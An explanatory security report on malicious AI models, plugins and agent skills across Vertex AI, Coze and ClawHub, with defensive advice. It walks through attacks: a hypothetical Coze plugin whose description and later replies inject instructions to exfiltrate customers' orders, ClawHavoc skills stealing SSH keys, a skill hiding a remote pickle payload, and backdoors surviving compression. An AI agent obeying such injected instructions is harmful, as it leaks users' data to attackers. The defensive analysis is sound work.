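When a user deploys a hub's model through Model Garden, the catalogue in Google's Vertex AI, Google can refuse to deploy it if a scanner has flagged it, whereas Hugging Face usually just displays a warning. But Google relies on Hugging Face's scanners to find attack code in Hugging Face models. Unit 42 also showed in 2024 and 2026 that a malicious model could reach well beyond its own container.

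### Four sources of models

Model Garden offers Google's own models, models from companies that Google calls featured partners, and models from Hugging Face. Customers can also upload models to the Model Registry, a separate list of the models they have trained or imported. In August 2026, Google Cloud's overview of Model Garden described checks on the files of only two of these groups:

| Source of the model | Check on its files | If the check finds a problem |
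|---|---|---|
| Google | none described | not applicable |
| Featured partner | a checkpoint scan "to ensure authenticity" | not described |
| Hugging Face | scans by Hugging Face and an outside scanner | Google blocks unsafe models and marks suspicious ones |
| Customer's upload | none described | not applicable |

The lack of a documented check matters least for Google's own models. For example, Google Cloud's *Use models in Model Garden* shows how to load the weights of Gemma 3, an open model, from a bucket (a named storage area) that Google controls. The missing check matters more for models that customers upload, because those can come from anywhere. Someone who downloads a model from ModelScope and uploads it to the Model Registry gets no documented malware scan from either platform.

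Customers can't tell from Google's description of the partner scans whether Google looks for attack code in partner models. "Authenticity" normally means that the files came from the partner unchanged, but a scan usually means a search for harmful content.

Google also tests the containers it supplies and scans them for known vulnerabilities. This helps against flaws in loading software, such as those in transformers and vLLM that let a configuration file run code. But Google makes customers responsible for using the latest container version, so an endpoint nobody has updated for a year may still have an old flaw.

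Customers can also benefit from how Google sets up its servers. In 2023 researchers found flaws in TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models, that let anyone who could reach its management interface load a model from any source and run code. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, the flaws did not affect PyTorch models deployed on Vertex AI, because Google does not expose that interface there.

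### How Google handles Hugging Face models

Google Cloud's *Hundreds of thousands of AI models on Hugging Face* advertises one-click deployment for far more models than the 200 or so in Model Garden's curated set. Google can't have reviewed each of them by hand. In December 2025, Google Cloud's guide to Hugging Face models said that Google automatically adds the latest and most popular ones and generates their deployment settings. Google has verified these settings for only some models.

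This selection tends to keep out obscure uploads such as lqc_model, the fake Qwen2 model, although attackers can fake popularity. Customers can still deploy an unlisted model with Google's ready-made notebooks. Google doesn't say whether its block on unsafe models also applies to that method.

For the models it lists, Google relies on scans by Hugging Face and a third-party scanner for malware, pickle files, Keras Lambda layers and secrets such as passwords. In September 2025, Google Cloud linked to Protect AI as the third-party scanner. Hugging Face has since added VirusTotal, but Google doesn't say whether a warning from VirusTotal alone would block a model.

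Google's two documents also differ on what happens after a scan:

| | Guide to Hugging Face models, December 2025 | Overview of Model Garden, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful model | Google removes it from the Hugging Face gallery page | Google blocks its deployment |
| Suspicious model | not mentioned | Google marks it, but customers can deploy it |
| Frequency of checks | daily | not mentioned |
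| Guarantee | explicitly none | not mentioned |

These descriptions may refer to the same system, but removing a model from the gallery is weaker than blocking its deployment, because a program can request a Hugging Face model by name without opening the gallery. Neither document explains what Google does if a scanner flags a model that a customer is already running.

Google's clearest disclaimer is in the guide: "we don't guarantee the absence of vulnerabilities or malicious code". There, "supported by Vertex AI" means that a model has been tested and can run on the platform, and Google recommends that customers do their own security checks before using a model in production. In the overview, Google recommends a thorough review only for suspicious models, so someone who read only that page might assume that an unmarked model was safe.

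Google's block is still better than a warning because a developer can't overlook a refused deployment. But the block can't stop an attack that the scanners miss, and it may stop harmless models that they wrongly flag as unsafe.

Google's "suspicious" mark is harder to use because it also applies to models that could run remote code. That description would include any model that needs its author's Python files, so DeepSeek-R1 and a repository built to steal passwords could have the same mark. A customer would have to read the Python files to tell them apart.

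### Approving models by name

A company can be stricter than Google by setting an organisation policy, a central rule about which models its staff may use. Without one, anyone with permission to use the platform can deploy any model in Model Garden, according to Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models*. Administrators can list either the models they allow or the ones they forbid. A policy can contain at most 500 entries, so only a list of allowed models can keep out hundreds of thousands of unknown ones.

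Each entry in the policy names a publisher, a model and an action, such as deploying or tuning, but not a version. If a company approved a Hugging Face model after reading its files and an attacker later replaced those files, the policy would still allow the model.

The policy also doesn't cover the Model Registry, so an employee could download a forbidden model from Hugging Face and upload it there as a custom model. The company can prevent this only by restricting who can upload and deploy models.

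### From model files to a running endpoint

To deploy Gemma 3, a customer chooses the model and version. Google's record for the model specifies a vLLM container and the bucket that stores the weights. When the container starts, it loads the weights from that bucket.

For a Hugging Face model, the customer's request contains the model's name on the hub, such as meta-llama/Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. If the model's author restricts access, the request also contains the customer's Hugging Face access token, which should be read-only in case code in the container can find it. Google's standard request has no field for a commit hash, although customers can change the container's settings and may be able to pin a revision there.

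Customers usually upload their own models with Google's Python software development kit (SDK) for the platform. The SDK copies the files to a staging bucket, and the Model Registry records where they are. When a customer deploys a model, Google's service loads its files into a container.

An attacker has different opportunities at each stage:

| Stage | What an attacker could do | What limits the damage |
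|---|---|---|
| Model files | publish attack code or a poisoned checkpoint | scanning and a list of allowed models |
| Storage bucket | replace the files before the container loads them | a bucket that the customer owns and few accounts can change |
| Serving container | run code, read users' questions and alter the answers | keeping passwords and unrelated data out of the container |
| Service account | reach other data with the container's permissions | an account that can read only the files the model needs |

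A service account is an identity for a program, with its own permissions in Google's cloud. Code in the container can obtain a token for the account and send it to an attacker, who can then use those permissions from elsewhere. The container protects the customer's own computer from the model, but how well it protects everything else the customer keeps in the cloud depends on the account's permissions.

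### Replacing a model during its upload

On 5 March 2026, Unit 42 reported to Google a flaw that let an attacker replace a customer's model without access to the customer's project, the part of Google's cloud where the customer keeps its work. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*, published in June, explains that the flaw was in how the SDK chose a staging bucket.

If the customer didn't specify a bucket, the SDK generated a name from the project's ID and region. If a bucket with that name already existed, the SDK used it without checking who owned it. Otherwise, it created one. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker who knew the project ID, which is often public, could create the bucket first and receive the customer's model.

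The attacker had to replace the file before Google's service read it. Unit 42 automated this step and recorded the times in its test:

| Time after upload | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds | the attacker's program detects the model |
| 1.4 seconds | the program replaces it with a malicious one |
| 2.5 seconds | Google's service reads the replacement |

The program finished with about a second to spare. However, the original model was only 601 bytes, so these times may not apply to a language model of several gigabytes.

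The malicious code ran when the container opened the model file during deployment. Unit 42 used joblib, a Python format built on pickle. Even with safetensors, an attacker could have substituted a poisoned checkpoint. The attacker would also have received a copy of the customer's model, even if the replacement came too late.

The attack worked only if the customer had left the bucket setting empty and the default bucket didn't already exist in that region. Both are likely in a new project, where a developer may follow the standard instructions. Hugging Face's scanners would not have helped, because the customer was uploading a file from its own computer.

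Unit 42 tested SDK versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, the latest at the time, and found both vulnerable. Google fixed the flaw in two steps:

- Version 1.144.0, released on 31 March, added a random string to the bucket's name so that an attacker couldn't predict it.
- Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, added a check that the bucket belonged to the customer.

Customers should use version 1.148.0 or later of the SDK and specify a bucket they control. The Hacker News (2026) advises checking everywhere the SDK runs, including notebooks and automated training jobs, because updating one server doesn't update the others.

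According to The Hacker News, Unit 42 saw no real attackers exploit the flaw. This is only modest reassurance, because an attacker would have replaced the model files in their own bucket, where the customer couldn't see it. Customers who uploaded models with an older version can look up the files' location in the Model Registry and check that they own the bucket.

Companies that track software vulnerabilities by CVE number could have missed this flaw. It had no CVE number when Unit 42 published its findings, and Google's security bulletins still didn't list it in early September. The bulletins did list CVE-2026-2473, a similar flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, a different part of the platform. Google fixed that flaw in version 1.133.0, but a company that updated only to that version would not have the ownership check for model uploads.

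### What code in the container could reach

Unit 42's replacement model stole a token for the container's service account. On paper this account has little access. Google Cloud describes the default account for custom models as able to read the model's files, and warns customers not to rely on it for anything else. But this describes the least that customers can expect from the account, not the most that an attacker could do with it. In Unit 42's test, the token gave access to:

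- files from other deployed models in the same tenant project, a Google-owned project that hosts a customer's deployments, including a complete model with its trained weights;
- the names of all datasets and tables that the customer had in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, and the lists of accounts allowed to use the datasets;
- logs that revealed details of Google's own systems.

Unit 42 doesn't report reading the contents of the BigQuery tables. The names and access lists would still help an attacker decide which account to target next.

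The access to other models is the most troubling result, because Unit 42 had reported a similar problem in 2024, in *ModeLeak*. The researchers deployed a malicious model in their own test project. It ran under an account called custom-online-prediction, whose read-only access was enough to download every other model deployed from the project. The researchers also obtained adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model, although Google's console did not let customers export the fine-tuned models.

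Google fixed the specific flaws that *ModeLeak* described. The token that Unit 42 stole in 2026 belonged to an account with the same name as the one in that paper, and it could again be used to read other models. The earlier fix had evidently not blocked every way to reach them.

*ModeLeak* also described a flaw in custom training jobs, which run a customer's code to train or tune a model. Someone with permission to create a job could use the job's service account to read and change all the project's storage buckets and to read its BigQuery tables. An attacker would have needed an account in the project to start the job, so publishing a malicious model on a hub would not have been enough.

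Agents had a similar problem. In *Double Agents*, Unit 42 deployed a malicious agent on Vertex AI and found that its default account could read the data in every storage bucket in the customer's project. Its token also covered Gmail and Google Drive, but the agent lacked the separate permissions needed to open them. Google responded by documenting the accounts more clearly and recommending that customers supply their own service account. It also assured Unit 42 that the agent's account could not alter production container images. Altering them would have spread the attack to other customers.

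### How narrow permissions help

Suppose a company keeps three fine-tuned models and customer records in one project, and one of the models contains attack code. If that model's service account can read every bucket in the project, the attacker can copy the other two models and the records. If the account can read only that model's files, the attacker can't copy them, but can still see whatever users send to the model.

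Google lets customers replace a deployed model's default account with one of their own, whose permissions they can restrict. They have to choose those permissions carefully, because Google's ready-made roles often include more than a program needs. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* gives the example of a custom role that lets an account send requests to an endpoint but not control it. If an application that only needs answers from a model used that role, someone who stole its credentials couldn't use them to replace the model.

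In *ModeLeak*, Unit 42 recommends testing models in a separate project from the live ones and letting very few people deploy models where sensitive ones are running. A separate project would have helped in both the 2024 and 2026 tests, since researchers used the stolen accounts to find other models in the same project.

Permissions protect much less against hidden behaviour. A poisoned checkpoint that writes insecure code needs no access to the company's files, because a programmer will copy the code out of the container. The scans Google describes for Hugging Face models don't cover this kind of harm. Hidden instructions in an altered chat template could also work on Vertex AI, since Google's containers include vLLM, one of the four engines on which Fogel and colleagues' instructions worked.

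### Azure AI Foundry and Amazon Bedrock

Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and Amazon's Bedrock also let customers run models made by other organisations. Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* comes closest to a direct comparison. By reusing abandoned Hugging Face names, the researchers gained control of a container with limited access on Vertex AI and obtained the endpoint's permissions on Azure.

This doesn't show that Vertex AI is safer, since *Pickle in the Middle* later found that a Vertex AI container could reach other models too. Customers choosing between the three services should ask each provider whether it scans imported models itself or relies on the hub, and whether it blocks flagged models or only displays a warning. They also need to know which account the model will run under, because that limits the damage from an attack that every scanner misses.

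## Coze, agent plugins and skills

Someone who builds an agent on Coze never receives a checkpoint, so a harmful pickle file or Python script in the model's repository can't run on their computer. But they can't easily check which model is answering, and a plugin, perhaps written by a stranger, can misuse any data the agent sends it.

Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to gain an ability. Many agents load them on the user's own machine, which gives malicious code another way to reach that machine.

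### From a prompt to a published agent

A builder on Coze starts with a prompt that sets the agent's task and limits. BestHub's *Building and Optimizing AI Bots with Coze* gives an example prompt for an agent that summarises documents, pictures and recordings. The prompt requires factual content and an answer with an overview and a detailed outline.

The builder then chooses a model. Fun with Large Models' *Low-Code Agent Framework Guide Part 4* lists ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Tongyi among the options. The builder can also set how much the answers vary.

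If the task has several steps, the builder arranges them in a workflow, tests it and publishes it for the agent to use. They can also add plugins, of which Coze had about 60 built in when BestHub's guide appeared, and a knowledge base of their own documents. Finally, the builder publishes the agent, for instance in Coze's own store.

### Who can publish a plugin

Developers can make a Coze plugin in two main ways. A developer who already has an online service can give Coze its address, a description and the inputs it accepts, and Coze then sends requests to that address. Alternatively, a developer can write the plugin's code in Coze's browser-based editor. HackerNoon shows this with a cryptocurrency price plugin, whose author installs a Python package and writes a function that requests prices from an outside company, CoinGecko. ByteDance hosts that function but doesn't control the data CoinGecko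 returns.

Developers don't need a company or a long track record to publish a plugin. Rare Earth Juejin Tech Community's *Step-by-Step Guide to Creating Custom Coze Plugins for AI Bots*, written for entrants in a programming contest, covers plugins owned by one person or a team. Listing a plugin in the public store is a separate step. According to a tutorial on BestHub, the developer tests the plugin and declares whether it collects user information and, if so, which data.

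A plugin receives whatever the agent puts into its inputs, regardless of the declaration, and a dishonest developer can answer "No". Some plugins also need a secret from the user. 302.AI's *Integrate into Coze* tells users to find its plugin in the store and enter an API key, a password for programs, from their 302.AI account. This is a normal way to connect a paid service, but a lookalike plugin could ask for the same key.

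It is less clear what Coze checks before listing a plugin in the store, or whether it checks again later. If the plugin calls the developer's own server, a single check gives little assurance. The developer can pass the review with a harmless server and change its program the next day, while the name, description and address in the store stay the same. A commit hash would not help, because the builder never receives the program that the hash would identify.

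Other platforms have more detailed public rules:

- OpenAI runs automated checks and a review before it accepts a plugin for ChatGPT or its programming agent Codex, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. Afterwards it picks up changes to the plugin's MCP server automatically.
- Dify, an agent platform whose plugins come as packages, requires developers to submit each one in a pull request, as Dify's *Publish a Plugin to Marketplace* explains. Its reviewers therefore have a package to examine.
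- Alibaba's agent platform scans each new skill. Alibaba Cloud's *创建 Skill* states that agents can use the skill only after it passes, and that the platform rejects it if the scan finds a security risk.

OpenAI's rule shows that a platform can review a server and still allow it to change afterwards. A platform could reduce the risk by testing servers at random times after approval, though a server might detect the tests and return harmless responses only to them.

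### Which model is answering

A hosted model can have hidden behaviour, just as a downloaded one can. The provider could also be running a different model from the one it lists, a problem that someone with a local copy doesn't have.

In Coze Studio, the version of the platform that companies can run themselves, the operator enters the address where each model's requests are sent. According to Coze Studio's *3. Model configuration*, that address can belong to the model's developer, to Ollama on a machine the operator runs, or to a relay, a company that passes requests on to a model elsewhere. The menu can show the same model name in every case. ByteDance may set up its own service differently, but its users can't inspect those settings.

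A provider can save money by substituting a smaller or more compressed model. The change may also be innocent, such as an unannounced update. Asking the model for its name is not a reliable check, because models often misidentify themselves and the operator can instruct them what to say.

A statistical test is more reliable. The tester sends the same question many times to the service and to a trusted reference copy of the model, then compares how often each answer appears. The test can still wrongly flag an honest provider or fail to detect a substituted model.

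Suppose the reference model gives a particular answer a share p of the time, and a substitute gives it a share q of the time. To keep the chance of a false accusation to 5% and have a 90% chance of catching the substitute, the tester needs about this many queries:

n = (1.96√(p(1 − p)) + 1.28√(q(1 − q)))² ÷ (p − q)²

The numbers 1.96 and 1.28 come from the two error rates. If p is 60%, the result depends heavily on how similar the substitute is:

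| How often the service gives the answer | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | about 27 |
| 50% | about 256 |
| 58% | about 6,300 |
| 59% | about 25,000 |

A very different model is therefore easy to catch, but a lightly compressed copy of the right one may take many requests to catch. The last row could also describe a provider that cheats only part of the time. If it sends nine requests in ten to the real model and the tenth to a model that gives the answer 50% of the time, the overall rate is 59%. Mixing the two models this way means the test needs about a hundred times as many requests.

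A tester would combine results from many questions, which usually takes fewer queries in total than relying on a single question. Some services also report the probability the model assigned to each token, so the tester can compare those probabilities instead of estimating them from thousands of answers, but an ordinary chat with a finished agent gives only the text.

The calculation assumes that the tester knows the reference model's answers precisely. That is possible for DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, but not for a closed model such as Doubao. With a closed model, the tester can only compare today's answers with earlier ones, which may show that the model has changed but not what it was originally. Repeated tests also produce false alarms. At a 5% false-positive rate, daily tests of an honest service would wrongly flag it about 18 times a year unless the tester used a stricter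 threshold.

Even a correct alarm shows only that the answers differ. This can happen because the platform added its own instructions, changed how much the answers vary or used different serving software. A service that passes may still be running a copy with a backdoor. The test is most useful for catching a provider who sells a cheap model under the name of an expensive one.

### How a harmful plugin could steal a shop's orders

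Suppose an online shop builds a customer service agent with three plugins. One looks up orders, one messages staff through Lark (ByteDance's workplace app), and one converts currencies and comes from an unknown developer.

The attack can start with the converter's description, because a model relies largely on a plugin's description to decide when to call it and what to send. The converter's developer writes that the agent should call it whenever a customer mentions a price, and should include the customer's name, email address and recent orders "for accuracy". The model sends these details to the converter's server, which stores them and returns the right price in euros, so neither the shop nor the customer notices anything wrong.

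Later the developer changes the server so that some replies contain both the converted price and an instruction for the agent to look up other customers' orders and send them to the converter. This is a prompt injection, and the agent may follow it.

A permission limiting the converter's input to one number and two currency codes would have stopped both thefts. The input would then have no field for an email address or a list of orders, however the developer worded the description or the reply. The platform has to enforce the limit outside the model, because a model that follows the attacker's instruction may also ignore a rule in its prompt.

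However, an attacker who publishes a plugin chooses its inputs. The builder can reject a currency converter that asks for an email address, or call it from a fixed workflow step that passes only the amount and the currencies.

This limit covers only the converter, so the attacker might instead tell the agent to send the orders through Lark. Coze Studio's *4. Plugin Configuration* describes a Lark message plugin that can send messages and retrieve old ones, and a calendar plugin that can create, change and delete events. An agent that only needs to alert staff should be able to message only those staff, and it doesn't need their old messages. The order plugin should return only the orders of the customer in the conversation.

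Defences that mark outside content as untrusted are more promising for plugins than for altered chat templates, because a plugin's reply arrives separately and the software can mark it. The plugin's description is harder to deal with, because the agent needs to follow it to use the plugin.

### What ChatGPT's first plugins had in common with Coze's

OpenAI's earlier plugin store worked much like this. *Security study based on the Chatgpt plugin system* (Ren, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Queensland, examined the store, which had more than 1,000 plugins. Each plugin consisted of a manifest (a file with its name, descriptions and login method) and a list of the requests that the developer's own server accepted.

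A ChatGPT plugin's manifest had separate descriptions for people and for the model. ChatGPT used the model's version to decide which plugin should handle a request, then sent the request to that plugin's server. A user could therefore see a harmless description in the store while the model received a different one.

Ren compares this with browser extensions. Their developers upload the complete program to Google's or Mozilla's store, so those companies can examine the code that users will run, though their reviews may miss things. OpenAI received a description of a service, and the developer could update the service at any time.

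The thesis tested plugins in three ways. It checked whether outsiders could open their manifests, sent requests to their servers, including some the servers should have refused, and compared what each plugin declared with what it did. In one case, several plugins from the developer MixerBox shared a manifest. These tests mainly find careless developers. A server could refuse every unauthorised request and still keep all the data it receives from authorised ones.

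OpenAI later moved to a store for GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT. Ren saw new risks in the store, including stolen names, imitated brands and less information for users about what they were using.

### The malicious skills on ClawHub

Much more evidence exists about skills, most of it from ClawHub, the official marketplace for the agent program OpenClaw. A skill there is a folder containing a text file of instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. OpenClaw runs on the user's machine, and Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* warns that a skill can read and write files, use the network and run commands there. A malicious skill may not need a script, because the agent can follow harmful instructions written in plain English.

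In early 2026, the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341, nearly one in eight, were malicious (The Next Web, *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware*, 2026). By comparison, MalHug found fewer than one malicious model in 7,000 on a copy of Hugging Face.

Koi traced 335 of the 341 malicious skills to a single campaign, ClawHavoc, so the share reflects one group of attackers more than skill authors in general. Of the other 2,522 skills, six were malicious, or about one in 420. The marketplace was small and had few checks, which allowed one campaign to supply more than a tenth of its skills.

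Skills in the ClawHavoc campaign imitated popular tools, with names such as YouTube Summarize Pro. According to Tencent, the instructions in SKILL.md stole SSH keys, which can be used to log in to other computers, while a script installed the infostealer Atomic Stealer. At the campaign's peak, five of the seven most downloaded skills on the site were malicious.

Tencent's account of the campaign's size is very different from Koi's:

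| | Koi, as reported by The Next Web | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills in ClawHavoc | 335 | 1,184 |
| Compromised publisher accounts | not given | 12 |
| Installations | not given | 247,693 |
| Stolen cryptocurrency | not given | $2.3 million |

Tencent wrote its article in April, so its total may include skills that appeared or were identified after Koi's audit. Tencent doesn't explain how it confirmed the installations or the losses. The installation count deserves particular caution because ClawHub's counters were easy to manipulate.

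In March 2026 the security company Silverfort found that anyone could raise a skill's download count without logging in. To demonstrate the flaw, it published a skill that supposedly connected agents to Outlook but also sent out data disguised as routine usage statistics, then pushed the skill to first place in the rankings. Tencent says that OpenClaw's agents prefer skills with many downloads when they choose tools for themselves, so a fake count could lead an agent to install a harmful skill without any person being deceived.

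### A skill that passed ClawHub's checks

After ClawHavoc, ClawHub removed the malicious skills and introduced four checks:

1. It searches code files for functions and patterns known to be dangerous.
2. It searches SKILL.md for five types of prompt injection.
3. It gives the instructions, the requested permissions and other details to a language model, which judges them on five criteria.
4. It sends files to VirusTotal to look for known malware.

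These checks can catch a skill that openly tells an agent to steal keys, but Tencent found a skill that passed them all. It was presented as a tool for restoring the saved state of a group of computers, and its professional documentation included diagrams and security advice. Its Python script downloaded data from an outside server, decoded it and opened it as a pickle, so whoever ran the server could run code on the user's machine.

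The skill's own files contained no such code. As with the fake Privacy Filter, the attacker could keep the harmful part elsewhere and change it at any time. A tool of this kind also has a plausible reason to use the network, so the permissions it requested didn't look excessive.

The server had disappeared by the time Tencent examined the skill, so the researchers built a replacement to show how the attack would work. They don't report any victims. The script was named poc.py, and "PoC" usually stands for "proof of concept", so a researcher may have written it. Even so, the case is good evidence that a dangerous skill could get through the checks.

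Tencent's scanner, AIG, marked the skill as high-risk because it analyzed the download, the decoding and the pickle together. Tencent recommends AIG in the same article. One successful detection chosen by Tencent doesn't show how often AIG catches such skills, or how many harmless ones it flags.

### What the larger scans counted

Tencent used AIG on nearly 50,000 ClawHub skills from 15,427 developers. It found that 27,818 of them requested network access, which it reported as 74.6% of the total. But 27,818 is only about 56% of 50,000, and the reported percentage implies a total of about 37,300 skills. The researchers may have left out duplicates or skills without readable permissions, but the article doesn't say so.

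Even a harmless skill may need network access, for example to check the weather. A skill that can both read private files and send data out is more dangerous, but a backup tool may need both permissions. These counts therefore measure how much damage skills could do if their authors were dishonest.

Some authors publish skills faster than anyone could carefully write them. One account published 955 in three months, or more than ten a day. Tencent suspects the account generated them from templates, and advises users to be cautious about any author with more than 200 skills. Mass production makes a lookalike campaign easier to run, though most of these skills may be low-quality rather than malicious.

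SkillScan, a research tool from January 2026, analysed 31,132 of the 42,447 skills its developers collected from two large marketplaces. It first checks a skill's code and text for risky patterns, then uses a language model to interpret them in context. It recognises 14 kinds of weakness, including prompt injection and unnecessary permissions.

| Finding | Share of the 31,132 skills |
|---|---|
| At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
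| Could send data to outsiders | 13.3% |
| Could gain more permissions than it should have | 11.8% |
| Serious patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent | 5.2% |

In the developers' tests, 86.7% of the skills that SkillScan flagged had a vulnerability, and it detected 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If it did equally well on the full collection, about 7,045 of the 8,126 skills it flagged were vulnerable, and it missed about 1,500 others. About 27% of the collection would then be vulnerable, which is close to the share SkillScan flagged because the false positives and the misses largely offset each other.

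The 5.2%, about 1,600 skills, is harder to interpret because the accuracy figures are for finding vulnerabilities, not for judging an author's intentions. A skill that uploads far too much data through carelessness can look the same as one written to steal it.

Skills with scripts were more often vulnerable than skills with instructions alone, with an odds ratio of 2.12. If 20% of instruction-only skills were vulnerable, for example, that ratio would mean about 35% of skills with scripts were, or roughly 1.7 times as many rather than 2.12. Refusing every skill that contains scripts would lower the risk but not remove it, because instruction-only skills can be vulnerable too.

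Two other studies found even higher figures. The security company Snyk studied 3,984 skills for four agent programs and, according to The Next Web, found security flaws in 36% of them. The Next Web also reports that Snyk classed about 900 skills as malicious, "roughly 20 per cent of the total". But 900 is nearly 23% of 3,984, so the 900 may refer to a different collection. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University audited 2,500 ClawHub skills with a tool called SkillProbe. Tencent reports that more than 90% of the highly downloaded ones failed.

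These results are compatible, because a skill can fail a strict audit without having an exploitable flaw, and can have an exploitable flaw without being malicious. Koi's 341 skills are the best evidence here of actual attacks, while the larger percentages mostly show how carelessly people write skills. The SkillProbe result suggests that choosing a popular skill gives little protection, even if nobody has faked its downloads.

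### How far this applies to Coze

No one appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious plugin in Coze's store. That is weak evidence of safety, because a plugin's code stays on ByteDance's or the developer's server, and outside researchers can only read the plugin's description, send it requests and see what comes back. Koi and Tencent could scan all of ClawHub's skills because ClawHub delivers the skill files themselves.

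ClawHavoc's method would not work unchanged against an agent that runs on ByteDance's servers. The agent can't read the SSH keys on the builder's laptop or install an infostealer there. An attacker would have to steal what the agent can reach, such as customers' messages, documents in the knowledge base or a key that the builder entered for a plugin. The risk is closer to ClawHub's if a team gives its agent a plugin that can run commands on the team's machines.

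Misleading names and descriptions would work on Coze as they do elsewhere, because people and models use them to choose tools. Fake popularity might work too, depending on how well ByteDance protects its counters. Koi's percentages for ClawHub can't be applied to Coze, because ClawHub was weeks old when Koi examined it and had not yet introduced its security checks, whereas ByteDance runs a commercial platform and can remove a plugin for all its users at once.

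### Security flaws in Coze Studio

Coze Studio had two CVE entries by 2026, both for mistakes in ByteDance's software rather than for malicious plugins or compromised models.

| Flaw | Mistake | Affected versions | Published | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9604 | encryption keys written into the code | 0.2.0 to 0.2.4 | August 2025 | 3.7, low |
| CVE-2026-7023 | the database tool could run an attacker's commands | up to 0.5.1 | April 2026 | 6.3, medium |

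CVE-2025-9604 was a hard-coded key in the part of Coze Studio that encrypts data for plugins. Since Coze Studio's code is public, anyone could read the key. An attacker would also need to obtain data encrypted with it, such as the token that lets a plugin use somebody's account. GCVE's *coze-studio aes.go hard-coded key* (2025) rates the attack as difficult and lists no known exploitation. The developers replied that they would let operators set their own keys.

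CVE-2026-7023 is an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker's text become part of a database command. VulDB's *coze-studio <= 0.5.1 SQL Injection via Input Validation Bypass* attributes it to a bypass of the program's input check. An agent that stores customer records in a database would be a natural target, and an attacker might not need to publish a plugin to reach it.

Both entries cover the version that companies install themselves, so they don't show that ByteDance's hosted service had the same flaws. A company that runs Coze Studio to control which models its agents use also has to install the security updates itself.

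## How flagged models spread through copies and applications

A model hub can't remove a model from the machines of people who have downloaded it. When Hugging Face disables a repository, it stops new downloads from that address, but anyone who already has the files keeps them and can upload them again. By contrast, ByteDance can remove a harmful Coze plugin from every agent at once, because the agents have to call a service that ByteDance can block.

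The longer a malicious model stays online, the more copies people can make. Screenshots suggest that the two nullifAI models had been on Hugging Face unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025).

### What survives each kind of copy

The loading library keeps an exact copy of a model in its cache folder, and a company may keep another in a private registry, an internal store of approved models. People also publish exact copies, called mirrors, for good reasons. *GGUF / GGML model mirror*, a Hugging Face repository with four compressed models, explains that original repositories are sometimes reorganised or deleted, and that the mirror keeps a fixed set of files at a stable address. Such a mirror would also preserve a malicious model if the original were deleted.

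Other copies are new files made from the old ones. What they carry over depends on how somebody made them:

| Step | Attack code | Chat template | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy in a cache or mirror | survives | survives | survives |
| Conversion from pickle to safetensors | lost from the weight file; Python files survive if copied | survives if copied | survives |
| Compression to GGUF | lost | usually survives | probably survives |
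| Fine-tuning | lost from the weight file; Python files often survive | usually survives | often survives, but may weaken |
| Container image with the model inside | survives | survives | survives |
| Application that downloads the model by name | depends on the hub's current files | depends on the hub's current files | depends on the hub's current files |

Attack code in a pickle file disappears during conversion because the converter writes only the model's weights to the new file. But opening the old file can run the code, so a malicious model may harm the person who converts it but not the people who use the converted copy. Fine-tuning has a similar effect because the training program loads the old weights, changes them and saves them in a new file, which normally doesn't include the attack code even if it is also a pickle file. Attack code in Python files lasts longer because variants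 of a model with an unusual design still need the code that defines that design.

A chat template, including any instructions hidden in it, usually stays with the model. Pillar Security attributes part of GGUF's popularity to the convenience of having everything in one file.

A backdoor is part of what a model has learned. Compression is meant to preserve the model's answers, so it will probably preserve the backdoor too. An attacker can also design a model that becomes harmful only when someone compresses it. Further training may weaken a backdoor, but it did so slowly in Souly and colleagues' test.

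Exact copies of the Mir2k models still contain the Windows trojan, but a program that builds a new GGUF file from the listed weights leaves it out. Renaming an exact copy would not make it safe because, according to ThreatRoundup, the final version of the command the model printed searched the user's whole profile for the largest GGUF file, whatever its name.

### A takedown removes one repository

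Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious GGUF models by 29 November 2026, but on that day Cornelißen found that Ollama still offered a model called timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber. Its page showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen downloaded only the model's manifest, which lists each file with its hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. The model's hash matched that of the malicious file from Hugging Face.

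The account name was the same on both sites, so the attacker probably uploaded the Ollama copy too. The model's name was different, and timdedid had already used three names on Hugging Face for three identical files. A company that searched its servers for one of those names could miss the others. Cornelißen therefore recommends checking caches and internal registries by hash, which also finds renamed files. However, an altered file, such as a recompressed copy of the model, would have a different hash but could contain the same malicious template.

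A hub that removes a model may also leave up similar ones from the same account. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of the open model GLM-5.3 that a user called Audnai had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported a month later that Audnai still had another version there with its safety restrictions removed. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one such model and not others. The case concerned content policy, not malware, and the two models may differ in ways that justify removing only one.

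When attackers use several platforms, researchers often have to notify each one, as Pluto Security did with the fake Qwen2 models. JFrog reported the Roblox campaign to Hugging Face and GitHub, and TechRadar wrote that Hugging Face had disabled the campaign's pages on its site while GitHub was still investigating. JFrog saw at least three waves of the campaign and thinks the attackers expect each set of pages to last only a couple of days and have the next set ready by then.

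### Where flagged models turn up

Nguyen and colleagues measured how widely people use models that a scanner has flagged. They searched public code on GitHub for the exact names of the 16,977 models in Protect AI's database. They also looked for software packages published from the matching repositories and used Hugging Face's records to find fine-tuned derivatives and Spaces.

| Where the team looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
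|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

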